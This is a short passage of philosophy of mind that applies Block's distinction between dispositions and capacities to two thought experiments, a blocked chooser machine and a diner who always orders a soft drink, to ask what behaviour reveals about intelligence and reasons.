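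The Blocked chooser is a harder case for the behaviourist, because it matches the Fixed machine on every input and every menu. Block's distinction between a disposition and a capacity could help. A disposition is a set of conditionals about inputs and outputs, such as "if the input is 3, it emits y". A capacity adds internal conditions, such as "if the input is 3 and its fuses are intact, it emits y". Block introduces capacities so that a paralysed person can still count as intelligent. If we allow "and the backup is disconnected" as an internal condition, the Blocked chooser has a capacity to emit y that the Fixed machine lacks. But an observer can discover the backup only by looking inside. Block says that a strict behaviourist may find this too great a concession.

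The reply from dispositions works much better for List's diner. He always orders a soft drink, but he could talk about that choice for an hour and respond sensibly to whatever his friends asked. No table could hold all the answers he might give, so the argument from size applies to him even though his orders never vary. His answers would be excellent evidence that he is intelligent, but weaker evidence that he orders soft drinks for the reasons he gives, because someone who ordered out of habit could talk just as fluently about disliking wine. His friends would learn more by changing one of those reasons, perhaps by finding a wine he enjoyed, and seeing what he ordered next.
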